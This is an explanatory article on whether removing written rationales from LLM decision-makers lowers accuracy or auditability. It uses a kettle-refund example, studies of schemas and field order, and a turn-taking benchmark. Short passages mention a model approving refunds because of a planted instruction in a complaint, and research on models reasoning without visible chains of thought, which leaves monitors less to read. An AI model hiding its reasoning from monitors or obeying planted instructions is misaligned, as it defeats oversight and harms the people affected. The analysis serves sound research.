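# Does removing written rationales make language-model decision-makers less useful or harder to audit?

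## What is removed when a model stops giving reasons

A large language model (LLM) is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies and public bodies now also use these models to make decisions, such as whether to approve a refund, which patient to see first, or which applicant to interview. The software that acts on these decisions often needs only a structured decision, meaning an output in a fixed form, such as one label from a list, a set of probabilities, or a tool call (a command that another program carries out). A decision-only model returns a structured decision and writes no reasons before or after it. The term can refer to a kind of model or a way of running one, since developers can run many models with or without reasons.

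A written rationale is any text in which the model states reasons for its decision. People who debate whether a model needs one often merge two questions: whether writing reasons improves the decision, and whether reading them helps someone check it. The answers can differ, since a model might decide better after working through a case in text that nobody sees, and it might also write a paragraph that makes a bad decision look sound.

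### How a schema narrows the output

A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function known as softmax turns the scores *z* into probabilities:

`p(t) = exp(z_t) / Σ_v exp(z_v)`

The decoder, the software around the model, picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the result. Each token therefore depends only on the text before it, so a written reason can influence a decision only if it comes before the decision.

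A model that reads a complaint about a kettle may begin its reply with an apology, a question or some reasoning. A developer who needs only one of three labels can prevent this with constrained decoding. The developer supplies a schema, which describes the permitted fields and values, usually for JSON, a common text format for data. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) explains how the company's software enforces the schema. The software converts the schema into a grammar, works out after each token which tokens the grammar allows next, and sets the probability of all others to zero. For example, an opening brace is valid at the start of the output but not after the model has written half a field name.

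In an invented example, a model would begin a sentence of reasoning with probability 0.70, and would write REFUSE, APPROVE or ESCALATE with probabilities 0.18, 0.09 and 0.03 (treating each label as one token). The mask removes the 0.70, and dividing the remaining probabilities by their sum, 0.30, gives 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. This prevents the model from doing what it would most probably have done, which was to start working the case out, and adds no knowledge about refunds.

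So the guarantee is narrow. Masking limits what the decoder can emit but does not affect how the model scores the possible outputs, as *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) notes about its own guarantees. OpenAI also warns that a valid output can contain a wrong value.

The mask can also block tool calls. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that while a schema's grammar is active, a model cannot produce any text outside the grammar, including the tags some models use to call tools. A refund model that relies on those tags could not look up the order date. According to Anthropic's *Structured outputs* documentation, the grammar for Claude models applies only to the final output, not to tool calls or the model's preliminary thinking, so a fixed-form answer does not prove that the model skipped the reasoning.

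### One refund request, four set-ups

In a hypothetical case, a customer writes that the kettle she bought 38 days ago leaks from the base, and she asks for a refund. The shop's policy allows refunds for any reason within 30 days and for defects within 90.

| Set-up | What the model writes | What the shop's record holds |
|---|---|---|
| A. Decision only | `{"decision": "REFUSE"}` | The same |
| B. Decision, then rationale | `{"decision": "REFUSE", "reason": "The purchase falls outside the 30-day return window."}` | The same |
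| C. Chain of thought, then decision | `{"reasoning": "Bought 38 days ago, so the 30-day window has closed. A leak is a defect. Defects qualify for 90 days, and 38 is less than 90.", "decision": "APPROVE"}` | The same |
| D. Chain of thought, then decision, with the reasoning discarded or hidden | The same text as in C | `{"decision": "APPROVE"}` |

The outcomes are exaggerated to make the difference visible. A capable model would very likely approve this refund without writing out any reasoning, and reasoning can also lead a model from a correct first guess to a wrong answer.

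The reason in B is a rationale that the model writes after giving its decision, whereas the chain of thought in C comes before the decision and can therefore influence it. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses a prompt of type B, which asks for an "answer" field and then an "explanation" field. OpenAI gives an example of C in a schema for the question of whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. The schema puts a field for reasoning steps before the answer, and OpenAI advises that such a field can improve the final response. For D, many recent models put their reasoning between markers that separate it from the answer, a format that *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) describes. A program can then remove the reasoning with one line of code.

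Making the reasoning field optional can turn C into B without anyone noticing. Anthropic explains that the output gives required fields first, in the schema's order, and optional fields afterwards. A developer whoVlists an optional "reasoning" field above a required "decision" field, intending C, will therefore get B. The output still contains both fields, and only their order shows that the reasoning could not have shaped the decision. Anthropic also warns that a field asking for step-by-step reasoning may trigger a refusal, and recommends asking for a short explanation instead. The fuller reasoning belongs in a separate thinking section, which an application will not keep if it saves only the schema's fields.

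### What each removal changes

Write *x* for the request together with its instructions, *d* for the decision and *r* for the reasons, and read the tilde as "sampled from":

```
A:  d ~ p(d | x_A)
B:  d ~ p(d | x_B),  then  r ~ p(r | x_B, d)
C:  r ~ p(r | x_C),  then  d ~ p(d | x_C, r)
D:  as C, then delete or withhold r
```

Going from B to A removes text that the model writes after it decides. The decision in B does not depend on *r*, so deleting the sentence about the 30-day window cannot change the refusal. But the model in B is told before it decides that it will have to explain itself, and this instruction may change the decision. An explanation can also affect later decisions in the same conversation. An agent that handles ten requests in one conversation has its first explanation in its context when it reaches the second request.

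*Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares A, B and C on survey opinions rather than refunds. Three open models of 12 to 14 billion parameters answered questions about affordable housing as respondents with a given party and housing status, with 360 matched answers per model for each comparison. Answers in B matched those in A 96.4% of the time for Qwen 2.5 14B, 98.6% for Gemma 3 12B and 79.4% for Phi-4. The models sampled each run afresh with some randomness, so part of the disagreement is chance. For Qwen and Gemma, an instruction to explain after answering changed very few answers. Phi-4's gap of about 20% could come from chance, the instruction, or both.

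Other, less conclusive evidence also suggests that the request for an explanation can itself matter. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) had 20 models choose between gambles while giving no explanation, a one-sentence justification or a mathematical one. Giving a one-sentence justification brought most models closer to the choice with the highest expected payoff, but GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, which both reason before they answer, hardly changed. The study did not separate explaining before the choice from explaining after it, so the shift could come from the instruction or from the extra text.

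Going from C to A changes the computation. The model runs once per token, so sixty tokens of working give it sixty more runs, each with access to what the earlier ones wrote. In C, the model's input includes "38 is less than 90" by the time it produces the label, while in A it has to get from the complaint to the label without writing down any intermediate steps.

Decisions change when the model writes its rationale first. Cai and colleagues found that these answers matched the decision-only answers 79.4% of the time for Qwen, 70.3% for Phi-4 and 64.7% for Gemma. Chance cannot explain much of the difference for Qwen and Gemma, because it would have shown up in B as well. On a four-point scale of support, Gemma's average fell by 0.356 and Qwen's by 0.161. Phi-4's average changed by only 0.011, even though nearly 30% of its answers changed: 15.3% became less supportive and 14.4% more so. Comparing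 only the averages would therefore suggest that reasoning made no difference to Phi-4. These results don't show that reasoning made the answers better, since an opinion about a housing project has no correct value.

Moving the rationale field to the end of a schema, so that a model explains its decision after making it, changes the reasons as well as the decisions. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) tested models on moral dilemmas with the reasoning placed either before or after the decision. Models that reasoned first more often chose to save the group over the individual. Their reasoning relied more on duties and rules when it came before the decision, and more on consequences when it came after.

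Going from C to D changes only the record. Given the same prompt and the same random draws, the model writes the same reasoning and reaches the same decision, and the shop pays for every token of it. If the shop hides the reasoning but keeps it, an auditor can still read it. Once the shop discards it, running the case again is a poor substitute, because the model will sample new reasoning that may differ from the original and may end in a different label.

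A and D look identical from the outside. A regulator who hears that a system "outputs only a label" still doesn't know whether the model reasoned or whether anyone kept the reasoning.

### Useful for what, and checkable by whom

The usefulness of these systems has four parts. Accuracy is the share of decisions that are right by some outside standard, such as the shop's policy. Calibration is how closely the model's stated probabilities match how often it is right. For example, among 100 requests where it gives APPROVE a probability of 0.8, about 80 should merit approval. Cost depends mostly on how many tokens the model reads and writes. Speed is how quickly the decision arrives.

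B and C may cost about the same, but B is faster because the decision comes first, and a program can act on it while the model is still explaining. D costs as much as C and takes as long. Once a chain of thought has concluded "so the refund is due", the probability on APPROVE may be close to 1 even if the case was doubtful. The probabilities in A aren't influenced by a written conclusion, but their calibration still has to be measured.

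Auditability is how well others can check, explain, contest or reconstruct a model's decisions from the available evidence. It covers at least four tasks that need different evidence.

The kettle's owner wants an explanation of one decision. B gives her a reason she can dispute by pointing out that a leak is a defect. With only A's label, she would have to guess which rule the shop thinks she broke.

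To find systematic error, such as refusing valid defect claims after day 30, the shop's manager has to check many decisions against the policy. The manager also has to do paired tests, running the same case twice with one feature changed to see whether it changes the decision. Both methods need only the labels. A few hundred rationales might suggest where to look, but the manager would still have to count the errors in the decisions.

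Detecting misconduct is a separate task. A model might approve refunds because a customer planted an instruction in the complaint, or to raise a satisfaction score. Monitorability is how well a monitor can detect properties like these from what it is allowed to see. A chain of thought may reveal a motive that isn't visible in the label.

An investigator reconstructing an incident, such as a thousand wrong refunds in one night, needs the inputs, model version, settings, tool calls and times. Reasoning also helps if someone saved it. The shop can log everything else in full under set-up A, and it can still lack some of those records under set-up C if it saves the rationales without recording which model version wrote them.

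### A convincing reason and a true one

Faithfulness is the degree to which a written rationale reflects what actually produced the decision. Plausibility is how convincing a reader finds it. Suppose two earlier refunds in the customer's file actually caused the refusal in B. The sentence about the 30-day window cites a real rule and reads well, but it is a false account of this decision. An auditor could not tell that from the sentence alone and would have to test it, for instance by deleting the earlier refunds from the file and running the case again.

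A chain of thought is more likely to be faithful than a rationale written after the decision, because it comes early enough to affect the outcome. But it isn't guaranteed to do so, or to show everything that did. The model may rely on something it never writes down, or the answer may be settled before most of the reasoning appears.

*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of credit that the same output can earn, as a prediction, as a rationale or as an explanation. Credit as a prediction requires accuracy and calibration on new cases. Credit as a rationale requires that readers or experts find the account coherent, informative and plausible. Credit as an explanation requires evidence that ties the account to whatever generated the decision, and that a system producing only plausible rationales could not also have supplied. Wang discusses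 LLM accounts of human decisions, so applying the scheme to a model's own refund decision is an extension, but it carries over well.

Wang's rationaliser consists of a good predictor followed by a component that writes a persuasive explanation. Together they can score well on accuracy and plausibility even if the explanation has nothing to do with the prediction. In set-up B, the model likewise chooses the label first, then writes a reason with the label in view. The reason may still be faithful, but neither a correct label nor good prose is evidence that it is.

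Wang gives a claim the stronger credit only if it names its target, rules out the weaker rivals, uses evidence suited to the target and stays within the task tested. For the kettle, the target might be "the model refused because the purchase was more than 30 days old". A narrator that always cites the best-known rule would write that sentence whatever the cause of the refusal. So the auditor changes 38 days to 28, leaves everything else the same and checks whether the model now approves the request. If it does so across many such requests, the claim has support for this model and this policy. The task is easier than Wang's in one respect, because anyone with access to the model can rerun it with a single fact changed, which is impossible with a person.

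### The case for written reasons and the case against relying on them

Liu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *DeLLMa*, use the phrase "human auditability" for the ability to explain decisions and verify their quality. They consider it essential in practice, because a user who can see why a model chose something can judge how far to trust the choice and can repair the part that went wrong. Their system gets there by taking the final choice away from the LLM. The LLM lists the unknowns that matter and rates how likely each value is, and its rankings of possible outcomes yield a score, or utility, for each action in each state of the world. Ordinary code then computes the expected utility of every action *a* over the possible states *θ*, given the context *C*:

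`U_C(a) = Σ_θ π(θ | C) · U(θ, a)`

and picks the largest. In the kettle case, suppose the LLM puts 0.9 on a manufacturing defect and 0.1 on damage by the customer. Approving scores +1 for a defect and −1 for damage, and refusing scores −2 and +1. Approval comes to 0.8 and refusal to −1.7. An auditor who dislikes the result can redo the sum and attack a particular number in it.

On problems of choosing a crop or a stock, Liu and colleagues report up to a 40% increase in accuracy over competing methods. They tested GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini 1.5, so the figure is out of date. The method's design is a more lasting argument for it, because the record determines the choice, which an ordinary rationale can't guarantee. However, the sum shows only how a 0.9 probability of a defect led to an approval, not why the LLM assigned that probability.

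Ordinary rationales can also help sometimes. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), people tried to predict a model's answer to a follow-up question. The model's explanation of an earlier answer could help when it stated a criterion that the model also applied to the follow-up. It was less useful when the follow-up changed a condition and the explanation was mostly about something else.

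The case against relying on rationales starts with how easy it is to produce convincing reasons. Wang cites an experiment in which people gave reasons for choices that the experimenters had covertly switched. A model trained on vast amounts of human writing is at least as fluent, and its fluency makes over-reliance more likely, which means accepting a wrong decision that the reviewer could have caught. For example, a supervisor who sees only REFUSE may open the policy and find the 90-day rule, while one who sees "The purchase falls outside the 30-day return window" can confirm that 38 is more than 30 and move on to the next case.

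## The same questions answered with and without written reasoning

A written rationale can mislead its reader and still have improved the model's answer. To test whether it did, researchers give a model the same questions twice, once with written reasoning and once without. The effect depends heavily on the kind of question, and the way these models compute explains much of that variation.

### How writing adds computation

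Nearly all LLMs are transformers, neural networks that pass each token through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer takes the numbers that represent a token, combines them with numbers from earlier tokens, and passes the result to the next layer. A model with 60 layers uses the same 60 to finish the phrase "salt and" as it does to answer a tax question in one token. If the tax question has steps that depend on each other, the model has to complete them all in that one pass.

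A longer prompt doesn't get around this. It gives the model more material to process side by side, but layer 20 can read only what layer 19 produced for earlier tokens, not what layer 50 produced. The only result that travels from the top of the stack back to the bottom is the token that the decoder picks. For a model with *L* layers, the longest possible chain of dependent layers before the answer is therefore:

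```
answering at once:              L
after writing n tokens first:   up to (n + 1) × L
```

The second figure is a ceiling, because many written tokens only keep the sentence grammatical.

Suppose the kettle shop lets a model approve refunds of up to £40 and requires it to escalate anything larger. A customer bought several kettles at £17.50 with 20% off, is returning three, and owes £4.95 for return postage. Written out, the decision takes four lines:

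```
17.50 × 0.80 = 14.00
14.00 × 3    = 42.00
42.00 − 4.95 = 37.05
37.05 is under 40, so APPROVE
```

A model that writes these lines does one small operation at a time. Once it writes 42.00, that number is part of the input, and the next line can start from it. A model that returns only a label has to do all four operations in one pass, holding 42.00 somewhere in its internal numbers. If it runs out of layers after two operations, it is left with 42.00, which is over the limit, and it answers ESCALATE. Today's best models can probably do this calculation in one pass, but a refund with nine items and three discount codes would be harder.

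Now suppose the shop only wants to route the message "my kettle leaks from the base" to billing, delivery or product faults. The word "leaks" is almost enough to identify it as a product fault. A model could first write that the customer mentions a leak and that a leak is a fault, but no later step depends on that sentence.

As a rough account, suppose a task needs *m* dependent steps and a given model can manage *k* in one pass. If *m* is larger than *k*, a model that answers at once has to guess part of the way, and writing out the steps can fix that. Otherwise, writing adds computation and a few new ways to go wrong. A model that gets each written step right 98% of the time, and never catches its own mistakes, gets through ten steps without an error only 82% of the time. Nobody can determine *m* for a real task, and *k* varies by subject for the same model, so these quantities can't be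 used for measurement. If this account is roughly right, removing written reasoning should hurt performance on arithmetic and logic but hardly matter for recognition, and the damage should shrink as models manage more steps in one pass.

The standard design fixes the amount of work per token, but that design can change. According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem*, OpenAI recently changed its architecture so that a model can compute for longer before producing each token of its chain of thought. This raises *k* without adding any text.

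### Sums benefit and recognition mostly doesn't

The best-known comparison across kinds of task is Sprague and colleagues' *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024), which pooled results from more than 100 papers and ran new tests of 14 models on 20 datasets. Chain of thought helped a lot on mathematics and logic and much less on everything else. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of school and university subjects, models were about as accurate answering directly as reasoning first, unless the question or the model's response contained an equals sign.

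Sprague and colleagues also separated planning a solution from carrying it out. Much of the gain from written reasoning came from carrying out the steps, and a program built for symbolic calculation did that better than the model's own text. This suggests that the kettle shop could have the model return the price, discount and number of items as structured output, and let ordinary code do the arithmetic. The decision would then need no prose and would probably be more reliable than one based on written arithmetic. The tested models are several generations old, so the size of the gains is out of date, but I expect the pattern to last longer because it is predictable from the architecture.

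Asking for explanations slightly lowered accuracy in image classification, a task close to pure recognition. In *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone*, Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) showed four models a few labelled pictures, such as flower species or pet breeds, and asked them to classify a new one. In the baseline condition, the models returned only the label. In the other four, they also had to give a short explanation, a list of visual features, a set of if-then rules, or statements in a formal logic. Accuracy fell as the demands became more formal, from 93.8% with the label alone to 90.1% with the logic. Each condition had 416 trials, so the drop was about 15 pictures.

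A model can recognise a spaniel without being able to define one in formal logic, and the steady decline suggests that the notation itself was part of the cause. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues also found that models were right more often when their explanations named features that actually separate the classes. This doesn't show that naming the features helped, because a clear picture makes both the label and the explanation easier.

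### Strict formats and the order of the fields

A schema can make an answer worse by leaving no room for reasoning, or by making the model write its reasoning as JSON. People have often blamed the JSON format for worse answers that were caused by the lack of room to reason.

Tam and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, reported that models reasoned worse under format restrictions, and that stricter restrictions generally did more damage. Will Kurt, who worked at a company that makes software for structured outputs, ran experiments on the same datasets and found that structure improved the results. He had a commercial interest in that result, but his objection to the earlier study was a good one. *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) summarises it as a failure to give the structured and unstructured versions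 comparable prompts.

The order of fields in a model's output can determine whether it reasons before it answers. Tam and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo on last-letter concatenation, which involves joining the last letters of some words, so that "Ada Grace Mary Joan" gives "aeyn". In JSON mode, the model put the "answer" field before the "reason" field in every response. It therefore had to produce the whole answer in one go, whereas a model that reasons first can write down a, e, y and n and then copy them. Its worse performance in JSON mode came from answering before reasoning rather than from the JSON format itself.

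When a schema puts the answer before the explanation, the model also can't correct its answer. In free text, it can point out a mistake halfway through its explanation and give a different answer. With the schema, it can at most write an explanation that contradicts the answer field, and software that reads only that field will miss the contradiction.

Yuan and colleagues at American Express tried to measure the effect of format alone. They gave GPT-4o eight tasks, including school mathematics, tracking shuffled objects, questions about credit data, and code. They asked for each response in plain text, JSON, XML or YAML, and every version included both reasoning and an answer. They also varied the instructions to check that the results didn't depend on one wording.

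The study found no causal effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios. The 48 scenarios are 24 combinations of task and format, each judged at two significance thresholds. At the stricter threshold of 5%, only two combinations showed an effect. JSON lowered accuracy on shuffled objects from 99.2% to 96.5%, while YAML raised it on last letters from 94.0% to 97.7%. Chance alone would produce about one such result in 24 tests.

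The study could still have missed real effects. GPT-4o scored 33.0% with JSON and 25.0% with plain text on a set of questions about running computer systems, and even that gap wasn't statistically significant. In the main experiments, Yuan and colleagues requested the format in the prompt rather than enforcing it with a grammar, so the results don't show whether masking itself does harm. OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason before it answers, was less sensitive to format than GPT-4o or GPT-4.1.

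Developers who see accuracy drop after adding a schema should therefore check whether the schema has a reasoning field, and where that field appears, before giving up on JSON.

Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested the instruction to "think step by step" in a Wharton School report, *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*. For models without built-in reasoning, the instruction slightly improved performance on average, but it also made answers more variable and caused errors on some questions that the models otherwise got right. Reasoning models gained little or no accuracy from it and took noticeably longer to answer.

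Asking for written reasoning lost value here because many recent models already work through a problem without being asked. Using a schema that only has room for a label is different, because it can remove reasoning that the model would have written by default.

### When a request for reasons changes the choice

Researchers can count errors on questions with a right answer. Many business decisions involve a trade-off instead, and asking a model for reasons in these cases can change which option it chooses.

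In the gambling experiment by Ge and colleagues, asking for a one-sentence justification brought most models closer to the highest expected payoff, and it usually helped more than asking for a mathematical one. A typical option offered a 70% chance of $100 and a 30% chance of nothing, which is worth $70 on average. Finding the better option takes a little arithmetic, so asking for mathematics should have helped most. Ge and colleagues call the result surprising, and it shows that more writing did not always lead to better choices.

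The models fell into two groups. Ge and colleagues correlated each model's choices with those of an imaginary agent that always maximises expected payoff, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The leading reasoning models scored between 0.86 and 1, and the conversational ones scored below 0.5. The 360 people who faced the same gambles scored 0.14. The conversational models were also much more sensitive to the order of the options and whether the prompt described an outcome as a gain or a loss.

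Asking the reasoning models for reasons hardly changed their choices, but this doesn't show that they would make the same choices without written reasoning. Even when told to output only the choice, they still produced hidden reasoning, as in set-up D of the refund example. Only the conversational models came close to a decision-only condition.

The experiment used only three basic pairs of gambles, with variations in order and presentation, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other choices. The highest expected payoff also isn't always the right target, since someone who takes a certain $60 over a 70% chance of $100 may just dislike risk. But for a shop that makes thousands of small refund decisions, the average payoff is close to what matters, and a one-sentence reasoning field is easy to test.

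Written reasons can also stop a model from answering the wrong question. Singh, Pathak and colleagues (2026) audited NormAd-ETI, a benchmark of 2,615 short stories about etiquette in 75 countries, in *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant*. The model must decide whether a character's behaviour is acceptable, unacceptable or neither. "Neither" is correct when the rule attached to the story is irrelevant to it. For example, one story about greeting a host and thanking her before leaving comes with a rule about dressing neatly.

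One label therefore covers two decisions, whether the rule applies and whether the character followed it. Singh and colleagues asked about each separately. A rule against wearing shoes indoors applies equally to the guest who takes hers off and the guest who doesn't. So among stories where the rule is relevant, a model should wrongly answer "does not apply" equally often for good and bad behaviour. The conflation gap is the difference between those two error rates, in percentage points.

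Gemma-4B, a small open model from Google, had a gap of 56.0 points when it saw the specific rule and answered with a single token. The study's overall figures imply that it called a relevant rule irrelevant in roughly 10% of the stories with acceptable behaviour and 66% of those with unacceptable behaviour. The model seems to have answered based on disapproval of the character rather than on whether the rule was relevant. When it wrote a short rationale first, the gap fell to 15.2 points.

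OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, a much stronger model, had a gap of −0.4 points on the same question with no reasoning, so there was almost no gap for a rationale to reduce. With a rationale, its gap stayed near zero, at no more than 2.2 points at any level of context.

This fits the idea that writing helps when a task has more steps than the model can manage at once, but the evidence is limited. Singh and colleagues ran each condition only once. Gemma's two runs also used different serving software, so some of the 40.8-point change may not come from the rationale. That figure measures only one kind of mistake, and the model's other scores changed only modestly.

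The choice of model mattered at least as much as the rationale. Qwen3.5-4B, an open model about half the size of Gemma-4B, had a gap of 11.4 points without a rationale, smaller than Gemma's gap with one. Because a different small model could do about as well using a fraction of the tokens, a developer who saw only Gemma's results might wrongly conclude that the task requires written reasoning.

The audit also suggests a way to get some of the benefit of written reasoning without the prose. The two frontier models could answer separate questions about relevance and compliance without mixing them up, and Luna did so without any reasoning. The kettle shop could ask for one label that names the applicable rule and another that records whether the purchase meets it, then combine them in code. If the model put a leak under the 30-day rule, an auditor would see at once where the decision went wrong.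 With a small model, the shop would have to check that the two labels are independent, because all five small models in the audit mixed up relevance and compliance to some degree.

### What newer models can do without writing

Luna's result could mean that removing written reasoning hurts performance less than it used to. One benchmark can't establish this, because Luna differs from the small models in size, training and much else. OpenAI has studied models' ability to answer without written reasoning more directly, though for reasons largely unrelated to refunds.

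*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026) examines what makes models better at reasoning without a chain of thought. The team treats this ability as a warning sign because a model that can work out a plan without writing it down gives a monitor less to read. The same ability is an advantage for a system that only needs to output a decision.

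The study found that two things raise the ability, some changes to the architecture and a lower perplexity in the base model, which is the model as it stands before developers train it to follow instructions or reason. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. OpenAI reports its logarithm, which is the average surprise per token over a text of *N* tokens:

`log-perplexity = −(1/N) Σ log p(token | earlier tokens)`

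OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports next-token prediction scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for the company's recent models. A perfect predictor would score zero. If these scores are natural logarithms, GPT-3.5 gave the correct next token a typical probability of about 37%, and a model scoring 0.76 gives it about 47%. OpenAI links the 0.76 model to its breakthroughs in mathematics, although the increase in probability looks modest.

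The link between perplexity and unwritten reasoning makes sense. To predict the next token of a computer program, a model often has to work out in one pass what the program does. Training on billions of such predictions rewards a model for doing more work in each pass. Chain of thought makes a model far more capable but, as OpenAI points out, does not lower perplexity. So perplexity roughly tracks the ability a model would keep without written reasoning.

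On that reading, the disadvantage of answering without written reasoning has not shrunk steadily. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi notes that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and attributes most of the progress in between to reasoning and other later training. The graph then shows sharp improvement from GPT-5.3 onwards. If perplexity is a fair guide, a large part of what models gained from 2023 to 2025 depended on written reasoning, so the disadvantage on hard problems probably grew during those years and would have begun to shrink only in 2026.

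That inference rests on weak measurements. OpenAI's figures are based on its internal code, which may be a poor guide to refunds or medical questions. GPT-4o also splits text into tokens differently from GPT-4, which changes the average per token. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about trends in AI, suspects the graph's shape is an artefact of measurement. thezvi doubts this but doesn't rule it out.

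GPT-6 Astra, a model in use, writes shorter chains of thought than its predecessor and more often leaves them empty or nearly empty, according to the technology news site The Stack. OpenAI says this goes together with an improved ability to do tasks without verbalising them first. The company is confident that architectural changes did not cause the shift. If so, the improvement must have come from something else, which is compatible with the finding that some architectural changes help. Inc. Russia's account of the November study describes the same trend across models from GPT-5 to Astra, which increasingly solve difficult problems without writing out the intermediate steps.

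None of this measures how much accuracy a particular model loses without its reasoning. Older models already lost almost none when routing a message or recognising a picture, so there was little room for improvement. The increase in what fits into one pass should matter most for decisions with a handful of dependent steps, such as the £37.05 refund, where a small increase can turn a guess into a correct answer. A long proof or a large programming job needs far more steps than any single pass provides, and OpenAI's description of chain of thought as a drastic increase in capability suggests that the loss there is still large.

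Average accuracy can hide losses on complicated cases. If 95% of a shop's refunds take one step and 5% take six, and removing the written reasoning lowers accuracy on the six-step cases from 95% to 55%, overall accuracy falls by only two percentage points. The shop may well accept that, but nearly all the new mistakes would affect customers with complicated orders. A test that sorts cases by the number of rules and sums involved would show the problem, and it requires only the labels and the correct answers.

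Inc. Russia cites earlier OpenAI research in which a fairly small model with a long chain of thought sometimes matched a stronger model with a short one. The small model was easier to monitor but used more computing power. An organization deciding whether to drop written reasoning may therefore be choosing between a small model that writes out its reasoning and a large one that mostly doesn't. The large model may be cheaper to run but leave less reasoning to check.

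## An assistant that decides when to speak

*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) tested the same model with and without written reasoning. The model, Qwen3-8B, is a small open model from Alibaba with a switch that turns its written reasoning on or off. It followed a group conversation and decided at each point whether to speak or stay silent. Both conditions used the same weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. This avoided the difficulty of comparing a small model that reasons first with a large one that answers at once, since two such models differ in many other ways.

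The version that made the best decisions gave no reasons, and the versions that wrote out their reasoning did worse. Mendi and Bent call this a trade-off between capability and auditability. Their evidence about capability is fairly good, at least for this model and this test, but they mostly assume that leaving out the reasoning makes the model harder to audit.

### Conversations written by another model

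*When2Speak* (Nama, Mendi and colleagues, 2026) uses synthetic conversations based on 16,000 questions from Yahoo Answers. For each question, GPT-4o mini picked a social setting and a reason for an assistant to step in, such as a factual error or an undefined term. GPT-4 Turbo then wrote a conversation among two to six people in which the assistant speaks one to three times, with a silence marker wherever it has nothing useful to add. The model being tested sees the last eight messages and chooses whether to speak or stay silent. Speaking is the correct choice about 13% of the time.

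"Correct" here means that GPT-4 Turbo wrote a line for the assistant at that point, though real people may not have wanted one there. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Chime In?*, asked 89 people to place 384 helpful messages in conversations they had just had. Everyone in the group chose the same ideal moment for only 30% of the messages, although most messages had a range of moments that the whole group accepted. A dataset with one label per moment will therefore count some reasonable interruptions as mistakes.

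Because silence is usually correct, an assistant that never speaks is right 87% of the time, and plain accuracy says little. Mendi and Bent use three other measures:

```
false-intervention rate  = wrong interruptions / moments that call for silence
missed-intervention rate = missed opportunities / moments that call for speech

F1 for an action = 2 × correct uses / (2 × correct uses + wrong uses + missed uses)
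macro-F1         = (F1 for speaking + F1 for silence) / 2
```

Macro-F1 gives speaking and silence equal weight even though one is much rarer, so an assistant can't score well by ignoring the rarer one. A perfect assistant scores 1.

### Reasoning helps before training and hurts after it

The main test had 400 moments. Mendi and Bent report only rates, but if 38 of the moments called for speech, every rate for Qwen3-8B corresponds to a whole number of mistakes. The counts in this table are calculated from that assumption.

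| Version of Qwen3-8B | Reasoning | Macro-F1 | Wrong interruptions, of 362 | Missed opportunities, of 38 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Off | 0.096 | 358 (98.9%) | 1 (2.6%) |
| Untrained | On | 0.536 | 84 (23.2%) | 22 (57.9%) |
| Trained on the decision | Off | 0.620 | 100 (27.6%) | 3 (7.9%) |
| Trained on the decision | On | 0.367 | 226 (62.4%) | 9 (23.7%) |

"Untrained" means the model had no extra training for this task. Without reasoning, it spoke at nearly every opportunity. Reasoning made it selective, but it then missed more than half the moments when it should have spoken.

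Mendi and Bent then fine-tuned the model to make the correct decision more probable as the next token after the conversation. This produced the best score in the table. Turning reasoning on in the fine-tuned model lowered the score to 0.367, well below the model's score with reasoning before fine-tuning. The training had rewarded only immediate answers, but it evidently also changed the model's behaviour after a chain of thought.

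The sample is only 38 opportunities, but the difference between 22 misses and 3 is too large to attribute to chance. The 95% interval for the missed-intervention rate is about 42% to 72% for the untrained model with reasoning and about 3% to 21% for the trained model without it.

The reasoning version also looks less impressive beside an assistant that never speaks, which would score about 0.475 on the same 400 moments. Suppose that a wrong interruption costs 1 and a missed opportunity costs *m*. The total costs are:

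```
never speaking:                     38m
untrained, with reasoning:     84 + 22m
trained, without reasoning:   100 +  3m
```

Never speaking is the best option if a missed opportunity is less than about 2.9 times as bad as a wrong interruption. Above that, the trained model is best. The reasoning version is not the best of the three at any value of *m*, so on this test Mendi and Bent are right to prefer the direct model.

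The jump from 0.096 to 0.536 is weaker evidence about reasoning than it appears, because the low starting score depends on the prompt. Mendi and Bent told the model that it was an "epistemic facilitator" and asked it to decide whether to intervene, and it always spoke. Nama and colleagues gave the same model a prompt that stressed restraint and asked for a single character. It then stayed silent on all 21,687 test moments, for a macro-F1 of 0.466. Because the model never varied its answer under either prompt, neither 0.096 nor 0.466 shows how well it could tell when to speak.

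A measure called AUROC could show this. It is the probability that a randomly chosen moment for speech scores higher than a randomly chosen moment for silence, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It doesn't depend on how readily the model speaks. The untrained model with reasoning had a modest AUROC of 0.637. Mendi and Bent give no figure for the same model without reasoning, so that model may have ranked the moments almost as well and only needed a higher threshold for speaking.

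### Larger models

Qwen3-30B, a larger model from the same family, showed a similar reversal on a smaller test of 200 moments. Before training on the decision, it scored 0.104 without reasoning and 0.494 with it. After training, it scored 0.713 without reasoning and 0.562 with it.

With reasoning on, training raised Qwen3-30B's score but lowered Qwen3-8B's. The larger model may have learned the task without losing as much of its ability to reason about it. If so, the conflict between training and reasoning is partly a problem of small models, but one comparison on 200 moments isn't enough to establish that.

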